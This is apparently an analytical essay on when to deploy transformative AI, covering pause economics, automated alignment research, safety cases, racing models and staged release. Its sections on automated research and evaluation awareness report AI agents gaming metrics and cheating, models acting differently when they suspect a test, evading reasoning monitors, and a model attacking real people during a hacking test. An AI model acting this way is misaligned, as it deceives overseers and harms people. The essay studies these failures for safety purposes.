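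In these models, how much future generations count depends mainly on the discount rate. At the 3% rate in Growiec and Prettner's main example, a year of life two centuries from now counts about 1/400 as much as one today. With γ at 1.5, their planner would therefore accept AI that was certain to end humanity, provided extinction was at least 196 years away.

Jones also tries a much lower discount rate. For AI that brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the tolerable risk falls from 7% to 3% when γ is 2. If the AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because Jones adds up welfare across everyone who will ever live. If the number of births stays the same and people live twice as long, the population is permanently twice as large. A planner who cared only about total welfare would accept a 50% risk of extinction for that.

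However, that planner is choosing between launching now and never launching. If waiting would make the launch safer, the same concern for future people favours delay, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2003.

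## Does waiting make deployment safer, and can tests show when to stop waiting?

Waiting makes deployment safer only if people do something useful with the time. Binder, Bostrom and Gan all assume a rate at which safety work lowers transition risk, but none of them measured it. Their answers depend heavily on this rate. In Binder's main example, the best wait is 39 years with steady progress and zero with no progress. Nobody can measure the rate directly, because a catastrophe of this kind has never happened. But we can look at what people would do with extra time, what they would need to do it, and how well similar work is going now.

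### What a delay could buy

The most obvious use of a delay is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers could also better protect their model weights from theft. Governments and companies could prepare society for misuse, for instance by fixing insecure software and stockpiling vaccines. Legislators could set up the laws, inspectorates and treaties needed to control a transformative system.

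| Project | Calendar time | Access to the advanced system | AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Some, because certain experiments run for days or weeks | Essential for failures that appear only in stronger models | Very useful where success is easy to measure |
| Security for model weights | A lot, for new hardware, buildings and staff checks | Hardly needed | Useful for finding and fixing software flaws |
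| Defences in society | A lot, for medical trials and factories | Useful for finding weaknesses before attackers do | Useful for design, less so for manufacturing |
| Institutions | A great deal, for negotiation and training | Useful mainly so that officials know what they are regulating | Of little use |

These differences affect when a pause should come. Vaccine factories and treaties take years however capable the available AI is, so an early pause suits them, though governments could also start on them today without a pause. Alignment researchers gain most from a pause once they have the advanced system to work with, which is the idea behind Bostrom's safety windfall. But a pause at that stage depends on keeping the dangerous system secure, because rivals and governments would very much want to steal it, and a thief might launch it at once. If that security takes two years to build, the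 work has to start long before the system exists.

Better institutions are the least certain benefit of waiting. Two more years would give a legislature time to pass a good law, but legislators often act only after something has gone wrong, and nothing goes wrong during a successful pause.

### AI researchers on measurable problems

AI labour could do many years' worth of ordinary research during a short pause. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents, working in parallel, the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People may one day face a similar task with systems more capable than themselves. According to the AI company Anthropic, the agents needed 800 hours of combined work to close 97% of the performance gap between a model trained this way and one trained on correct answers. The work cost about $18,000.

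*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. It studies ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests can measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), each in a small open-weight model. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and checked the score. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. The experimenters also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

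For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a further test that the agents did not know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour, while the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

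Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing test results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet spent about 60 hours trying out training data on it. The best resulting version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the model that Anthropic released. If this continues to work, each generation of models could do much of the routine alignment work on the next.

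None of these results measures safety progress in Binder's sense. Suppose deployment carries a 20% transition risk, and a quarter of that risk comes from failures that people can already measure. Removing 85% of that quarter would lower the total risk only to about 16%, and further work of the same kind could do little to reduce the rest.

Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on harder problems. Half-hour experiments allow hundreds of attempts, but some failures may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days, so each attempted fix would also need a long trial. They worry that this will make alignment improve more slowly than capability. A steady 10% a year, as in Binder's example, might therefore be too pessimistic at first and too optimistic later.

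### Work that is hard to check

Much alignment research has no score to improve, so someone has to judge which projects are worth doing and whether an argument is sound. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can judge which projects are worth doing. Experienced safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs where the researchers were strongly confident in their judgments. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced human and 50% for guessing.

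With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the humans had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model could not search the web, which is a good reason to distrust the exact figures. Models with more time and better tools might do much better, although the humans might too.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could mislead people even if no model sabotaged it. This research is supposed to produce an overall estimate of how safe the next system is. Where human judgment is poor, mistakes can enter that estimate unnoticed, and researchers may conclude that a badly misaligned system is safe.

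AI agents doing research have already cut corners in small ways. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from Arcadia Impact with three case studies, describes a well-informed researcher who did not notice that an AI worker had spent some of its time gaming its metric.

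One response is to use AI systems to research better ways of checking AI work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes having them run many experiments on oversight, transparency and detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goal. People can check these experiments more easily than they can check a theory of alignment, and better oversight would make later, harder work more trustworthy. This order seems right, but it means that the first part of any pause would be spent learning how to check AI research well enough to use it in the rest.

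### Could a pause make the launch more dangerous?

Opponents of pauses often point to overhang, the build-up of hardware and algorithms that developers could use all at once when a pause ended. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training runs normally grows fourfold a year. If chips kept accumulating at that rate during a two-year pause, the next run could be 16 times as large as the last, and nobody would have had the chance to learn from the models in between.

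However, chip makers expand because they expect customers, and companies that could not train larger models would probably order fewer chips. If growth fell to twofold a year during the pause, the jump would be fourfold instead of 16-fold. Regulators could also end the pause gradually. If they let training runs grow eightfold a year after a two-year pause, developers would need another four years to catch up to the size they would have reached without the pause, and researchers could study the intermediate models.

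These replies work better for hardware than for algorithms. Under McAleese's proposal to slow hardware progress, researchers could still come up with new algorithms and test many of them on models too small for a regulator to notice. Ending a pause gradually also requires regulators to still be in control when it ends. If the pause collapses because one country withdraws, the whole jump in capabilities may come at once.

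Overhang is a much weaker objection to holding back a finished system, because the developer can study that system directly. As long as the developer does not train a successor in the meantime, the extra months add to what people know about the system that will launch.

### How much would a few years change?

Supporters and sceptics of a short, well-timed pause disagree widely about how much it would reduce risk. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the right moment cuts the risk from 75% to 40%. McAleese guessed that each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, so a three-year pause would lower a 50% risk only to 47%. Neither figure is a measurement, and McAleese was writing in 2022, before AI systems could do much research themselves.

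Most of the gap depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Suppose AI does its share 20 times as fast as people would, and the rest still goes at human speed. If AI can take over 75% of safety research, the research as a whole goes only about 3.5 times as fast, because the human part becomes the bottleneck. A two-year pause then yields seven years' worth of ordinary research, which on McAleese's figure would remove seven percentage points of risk. If AI can take over 95%, the same pause yields about 20 years' worth and would remove about 20 points. Making the AI faster helps much less than increasing its share of the work. If AI did 75% of the research at a thousand times human speed, the pause would still yield only eight years' worth.

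The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that AI can take over most of the work on measurable failures. But the weak results on judging proposals, and the cases of cheating by AIs doing research, suggest that people still have to choose the problems and check the answers. So the lower figure looks more realistic for a pause that began now. A later pause, with more trustworthy AIs doing the research, could achieve more.

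A two-year pause would be worthwhile under both moral views even if it cut the risk by only seven points, raising the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 57%. At present death rates, fewer than 2% of the people now alive would die during the wait. The pause would also improve humanity's odds of long-run survival unless other dangers carried an extinction risk above 6% a year, which is far higher than Ord's estimates. The very old and the gravely ill are the most likely to lose by waiting. The calculation assumes that no rival launches in the meantime.

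### Thresholds and safety cases

Ending a pause when a system is ready requires a way to judge whether it is ready. Developers rely mainly on capability thresholds and safety cases. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to automate AI research, at which a developer should add safeguards or examine the system more closely. Below the threshold, the argument for safety is largely that the system could not do enough harm to need these measures. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases become more important as systems become capable of causing a catastrophe.

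An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models causing catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, its models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

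Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

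The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Evaluators working inside the companies may be able to check more.

METR agreed because the model's capabilities were limited. That is a good reason to release a model today, but it will not apply to a transformative system. To launch one, a developer would have to rely on the parts of the argument that METR found inadequate.

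It has also been hard to tell when models have crossed a threshold. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of mid-July, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. So the developer and an outside evaluator with extensive access to its data could disagree about whether the threshold had already been crossed.

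A company may not pause even when everyone agrees that its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's scaling policy sets out how the company manages risk as its models become more capable. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the third version dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company does need flexibility to correct a badly drawn threshold, but under commercial pressure it can also use that flexibility to avoid following a good one.

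### When the system suspects a test

Safety tests are less informative when models can tell that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This was METR's main worry when it reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March (METR, 2026). The problem has since grown. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

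A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic therefore looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how those choices changed, or even whether the model behaved better or worse.

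*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher writing as peralice, reports a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. In an environment that tempted it to cheat, the model cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

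Developers can also monitor a system while it works, usually by having another AI read its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on AISI's testing, that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI has found that its Astra models could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers instructed them to try. It also found that they were less likely overall than its GPT-5.6 Sol model to violate safety and security restrictions.

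Whether waiting improves safety therefore depends partly on what developers do in the meantime. Researchers can keep improving their tests of a finished system if developers leave it unchanged. But if developers keep training stronger models during the delay, each new model may be better at recognising the tests, and people may be less able to judge the model they finally release than the one they had at the start.

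### What a passed test proves

Suppose people think a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and they give it a test that a safe system passes 95% of the time. If the system passes, Bayes' rule gives the revised chance that it is dangerous. The less often a dangerous system would pass, the lower that chance is.

| A dangerous system passes | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
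|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 2.6% | 82% |
| 50% of the time | 12% | 71% |
| 90% of the time | 19% | 33% |
| 95% of the time | 20% | 20% |

In the third row, 18 of every 100 systems are dangerous and pass, and 76 are safe and pass. A system that passes therefore has an 18 in 94, or 19%, chance of being dangerous, hardly lower than before the test. A single pass was much more valuable in Bostrom's testing model, because he assumed that the more dangerous a system is, the more often it fails.

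Repeating the test helps much less if the system knows about it. Suppose a dangerous system misbehaves as often as Fable 5.2 cheated in peralice's experiment, and a safe one never does. Ten clean runs lower the chance that the system is dangerous from 20% to 0.4% if it doesn't know about the test, but only to 11% if it does. Both figures assume that the runs are independent. They wouldn't be if a dangerous system had learned to recognise the tests and behave well in all of them, and such a system could pass a thousand runs.

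Tests can miss rare failures even if the system never suspects it is being tested. If it behaves well in 10,000 test runs, people can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 3,300 runs. At 100 million tasks a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 failures a day. Most might be trivial, but a single serious one could cause a catastrophe.

Bad behaviour in a test is worth taking seriously even if the system thought the situation was unreal. During an AISI test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when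 asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model appears to believe about its surroundings.

To make a pass more informative, researchers need to know how often their tests catch dangerous systems. They can train models to be misaligned on purpose and see how many the tests detect, and Anthropic's August report draws on experience with such deliberately harmful training. But accidental misalignment might be harder to detect than deliberate misalignment. If the tests detect nine in ten of the deliberate cases but only one in ten of the accidental ones, people who see a pass will believe the risk is 2.6% when it is 19%.

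## What should a cautious developer do when rivals are close behind?

A cautious developer may know that its system needs another year of work and still hesitate to wait, because a less careful rival could launch something worse in the meantime. But if it moves as fast as it can, it may cause a catastrophe itself. Karnofsky named this predicament the deployment problem in 2022. Even building a powerful and safe system doesn't stop other people from building dangerous ones.

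Karnofsky compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers. Suppose a safe system takes only 10% more effort than a dangerous one, and each of ten developers has a 90% chance of making that effort. The chance that all ten will do so is about 35%. Careful developers therefore need enough combined power to contain the careless ones, either by stopping their launches or by limiting the damage. Karnofsky thought they would lose that power if they gave up building AI.

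### Magma and the monitoring agency

To work out what a careful developer should do, Karnofsky imagines a company called Magma in a world much like that of 2022. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, and expects to have six months to two years to make the system safer before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable one. An imaginary International AI Agency (IAIA), which could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty organisation, monitors AI projects around the world. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA both act well and trust each other.

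At first, Magma has no system that is both transformative and reliably aligned, so it works mainly on alignment. It protects its weights from theft and keeps its unproven systems from escaping. It seeks deals with competitors, including mergers, so that they have less reason to hurry. It also shares evidence and methods that could help others avoid a disaster. IAIA monitors projects, with the companies' permission if it has no legal powers. It endorses careful developers and pushes for penalties against careless ones. Both organisations share safety methods widely but withhold information that would mainly help a reckless developer go faster.

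The next phase begins when Magma is confident that some of its systems are both powerful and aligned. Careless rivals are still a threat, so Magma now has a reason to deploy quickly. It offers AI that repairs security flaws and looks for signs of dangerous AI systems, and it uses its aligned models to help align stronger ones. IAIA can now ask more of other developers, and might, for example, require their most capable models to do as well on alignment tests as they would if trained with the best known methods. Governments that refuse inspections might lose access to Magma's most useful products.

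The last phase begins when there is very little risk of anyone deploying misaligned AI. The main danger then is that people will use aligned systems to seize power. IAIA might try to broker a settlement between rival governments, while Magma might support a coalition that it expects to govern well.

This plan could fail if dangerous systems can do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times their resources. Karnofsky thought governments might then have to suppress dangerous projects, by cyberattack or the threat of military force if necessary. As a last resort, Magma might launch a system that carried a real risk of catastrophe because its rivals' systems were even riskier. He warned that a developer in this position would be biased towards believing that the world would be safer if it launched first.

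The scenario assumes conditions that favor Magma. No existing body like IAIA has the powers the scenario describes, and no developer has shown that it could justify the confidence needed for the second phase. METR found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment even in today's models.

### Why racing makes everyone less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

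A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 1.5 for the leader and 1.2 for the rival, and e is 1. If both took full precautions, the leader would win without any risk. But the rival could then cut its safety to just under 0.7 and win instead, which it would prefer. So the leader has to cut its own safety too, but it can stop at 0.3, because the rival would then have to abandon all precautions just to tie. The leader still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

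If e is 0.5, the leader can stop at a safety level of 0.6, which lowers the risk of disaster to 40%. The rival could draw level by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but it would then have a 30% chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win gives the rival a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.3, so the rival gains nothing by cutting its safety. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

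The table gives the average risk of disaster across all possible capabilities when µ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team has less to lose by cutting safety. When nobody knows any team's capability, cutting safety by 0.1 raises a team's chance of winning by about five percentage points, whether it has one rival or four. The cut does harm only if the team wins, and without the cut, a team would win half the time against one rival but only a fifth of the time against four.

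Information usually increases the danger because teams cut corners when they learn that the race is close or that they are weak. But when µ and e are both 0.5, for example, two teams run a 67% risk if they know each other's capabilities and a 78% risk if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement. An agency like IAIA would therefore have to be careful about what it published, since telling every developer how close its rivals were could speed up the race, while sharing evidence of danger could slow it down.

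In all these cases, the most capable team wins, just as it would if everyone took full precautions. Racing only adds risk, so every team would gain from an agreement to be careful. But the model assumes that all the teams understand the danger and want to avoid it, and a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to sign the agreement.

### What Karnofsky has revised

In 2022 Karnofsky worried that two companies might both want to slow down but keep going for fear of each other. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said this was not driving the AI race. He thinks too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and that they would welcome a better chance of winning if Anthropic slowed down. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, he would expect progress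 to slow only slightly.

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that it was more like meeting tigers in the wilderness, where someone who fights back has not broken any agreement. When the interviewer objected that company leaders might be more worried in private than in public, Karnofsky replied that he knew a fair amount about what they said in private and would be very surprised if most of them secretly wanted to slow down. Outsiders can't easily check this, and Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, acknowledges that he is not neutral.

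Karnofsky has also changed his mind about what companies should promise. In 2022 he hoped that leading developers would commit not to build or deploy systems that failed safety tests, and that such commitments would spread and eventually become law. Anthropic's old scaling policy set out the protections required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic replaced that policy in February (Anthropic 2026). In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he led the work on the new version, and argues that a company should not commit in advance to stopping while its rivals continue.

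Karnofsky's main reason is that the evidence may remain unclear for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky fears that if a company stopped then, people would think it was raising a false alarm. He also says that the prospect of an automatic pause put staff under enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, although he doesn't think they made unreasonable judgements.

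One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Another argued that Karnofsky had not been consistent, since he had once written a report in favour of "if-then" commitments.

Karnofsky has not ruled out a developer stopping while its rivals continue. He told 80,000 Hours that he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask whether a pause was likely to persuade governments or other companies to act.

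### Burning the lead

A developer can use its lead for extra safety work and still launch first if it finishes that work before its rivals catch up. How much safer this makes the AI depends on how long the lead is and how quickly the work reduces risk.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes how much time different levels of political support might provide. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years, similar to the verified slowdown in Axios' *First look* (2026). Plan B relies on the US government to secure one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D has little institutional support, and a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* puts the lead in Plan C at one to twelve months and acknowledges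 that so little time would not ensure a high degree of safety.

In late 2026, leads were near the short end of these ranges. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28. Three weeks later, it ranked a newer Google model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. These comparisons leave out unreleased systems, so the real leads could be longer or shorter.

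The delays recommended in the timing models are much longer than a three-month lead. With a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom recommends waiting 1.3 years if researchers learn quickly from the finished system and 9.4 years if progress is steady, while the recommended delay in Binder's main example is 39 years. Even the shortest of these delays is about five times as long as the lead.

Even so, three months could be valuable if a developer used them at the right time. The table shows how far a 50% risk would fall under Bostrom's assumptions about learning from a finished system, compared with steady progress of 10% a year.

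| Time spent on safety | Risk left with fast early learning | Risk left with steady progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 45% | 50% |
| 3 months | 37% | 49% |
| 9 months | 31% | 46% |
| 1.3 years | 26% | 44% |
| 10 years | 19% | 17% |

If learning is fast early on, a three-month pause would achieve more than half of what the full 1.3-year pause would, which is a good reason to save the lead until the dangerous system exists. If progress is steady, a three-month pause would make little difference, whenever the developer took it.

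Saving the lead has its own risks. The developer may misjudge how far behind its rivals are, and it could lose its lead all at once if one of them stole its model weights. Karnofsky now thinks preventing sabotage, such as someone secretly training a model to be loyal to them, may be even more important than preventing theft. A developer that used its lead to test a sabotaged system could finish the tests on time and still launch something dangerous.

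AI that improves itself could also make leads larger. Ord points out in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that a lab one year behind stays about one year behind while progress is steady. If progress suddenly accelerates, the first lab to benefit could get many years' worth of progress ahead. That lead might give it more room to slow down later. But to gain the lead, it would first have to let its AI improve itself, which may be the step it needed more time to make safe.

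### When "better us than them" justifies speed

Anthropic warns in its revised policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Whether this justifies hurrying depends on how likely a rival is to launch first and how much more dangerous the rival's system would be.

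Suppose a careful developer could launch today at a 20% risk of catastrophe, or wait a year and launch at 10%. A rival's system would carry a 50% risk, and whoever launches first prevents the other from launching. If q is the chance that the rival launches during the year, the risk from waiting is

0.5q + 0.1(1 − q)

The risk of waiting equals 20% when q is 25%. If q is 10%, waiting carries a 14% risk and is the safer choice. If q is 50%, waiting carries a 30% risk, and the developer should launch now.

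But the careful developer's launch might not stop the rival. Suppose the rival will launch within the year regardless, and neither system can protect the world from the other. The total risk is 60% if the careful developer launches now, but 55% if it waits the full year, because its own system will be safer. Going first is worthwhile only if it lets the developer contain its rivals, as Magma does in the second phase of Karnofsky's scenario.

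Every developer can make the same argument. Two companies might each believe that their own system carries a 20% risk and the other's carries 50%, and both would then hurry to launch, though at least one must be wrong. If their systems are equally dangerous, neither makes the world safer by going first. If the rival launches while the developer waits, the risk is then no higher than if the developer had launched today. If the rival doesn't launch, another year of work makes the developer's system safer.

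Governments may also care about who gains power. A government might prefer its own country's system to an equally dangerous one built by a hostile state, and the hostile state can reason the same way. This preference is the enmity in the race model.

A developer's confidence in its own caution is weak evidence that it should go first, because the developer knows more about its own precautions than about its rivals' and stands to profit from launching. Independent evaluators could provide better evidence by testing competing systems under the same conditions. But a company with better protections against misuse would not necessarily have a better aligned model.

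How rivals respond when one company holds back also matters. If they use the time to pull ahead, Karnofsky is right about them, but if they slow down too, the race is at least partly a coordination problem. A short delay by a single company, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, is a way to look for signs of either response while giving up fairly little.

A developer that hurried because its rivals were careless should be willing to use some of its lead to work on safety once it is ahead. If it instead uses all of that time to build the next model, its rivals' carelessness probably wasn't the real reason it hurried.

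Hurrying can also make rivals move faster. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a post reported by Fortune (2025) that the faster the labs race, the less likely anyone is to find a solution to alignment in time. In the example above, q is fixed, but in practice a successful launch could show rivals what is possible and help them raise money. A developer that counts only the time it gains on its rivals will underestimate the harm of hurrying.

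A cautious developer could avoid some of the problems with stopping alone by promising to pause if its main rivals also paused and outside inspectors could verify that they had. Karnofsky opposes a commitment to pause regardless of what others do, but he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible. The promise would never take effect if the rivals were determined to race, but it would give them a way to stop if they were racing only out of fear of each other. The companies would need to design any deal carefully, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

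## Who should get access first, and how far does staged release help?

A developer that decides to deploy a system can release it in stages, starting with a few trusted partners. The developer can then fix faults while few people have access, and the partners can use the system to prepare everyone else.

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that produced unusually fluent text. It at first withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. It published larger and larger versions over nine months and released the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each published version, so although OpenAI could have stopped releasing larger ones, it couldn't take back those already out. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's research on the release, later described a gradient from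 fully closed systems, through hosted and downloadable ones, to fully open ones. Most leading developers now keep their models' weights private and give some users access before others.

### What each step reveals and which steps are reversible

Developers usually use a model internally first, then give vetted partners access, and then release it to the public. Some also publish the weights.

| Step | What the developer can learn | What it can take back |
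|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | What skilled users can do with the system, and how it behaves on other organisations' networks | Access, but nothing that partners have already found or made with it |
| General release with safeguards | Rare failures, unexpected uses, and how determined attackers get round the safeguards | Access, at a high cost to customers who rely on it |
| Open weights | What people can do after removing the safeguards, if they publish it | Nothing |

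Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) shows how fast a developer can withdraw a hosted model. A government letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, and later that day Anthropic announced that it was removing two models from all its customers. It had already deployed one of them to hundreds of millions of people.

Nobody can do this with open weights, even if the model has few safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks.

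For the first step, developers choose partners who are unlikely to abuse the system, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence about how people who would abuse it will behave. Small trials also miss rare problems. If one user in 10,000 would find a way round the safeguards, there is only about a 10% chance that anyone among 1,000 people at 20 trusted companies would find it. Among a million users, about 100 would.

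OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives a limited preview the more modest aim of testing whether the safeguards limit misuse and still let honest users do their work. To look for attacks that its partners would not attempt, OpenAI ran automated attacks on the safeguards for the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip. Outside experts also tried to break the safeguards by hand.

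### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than all but the most skilled people at finding security flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running that system just by connecting to it.

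Anthropic decided against a general release of the model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, and that the company's scaling policy had not required it to hold the model back.

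Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, says the company invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It says a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

Within ten days, Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general release. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes it as a version of Mythos with the same underlying capabilities and more safeguards. Anthropic now said these safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, though Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually.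 Outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether the safeguards had improved quickly or Anthropic had settled for less than it had in mind on 2 June.

Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview itself to the general public. The public got similar abilities, with safeguards, about two months after the first partners got access. On 6 October, Anthropic opened three access tiers for security professionals, with less blocking than ordinary users face, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

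### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6 and Argon

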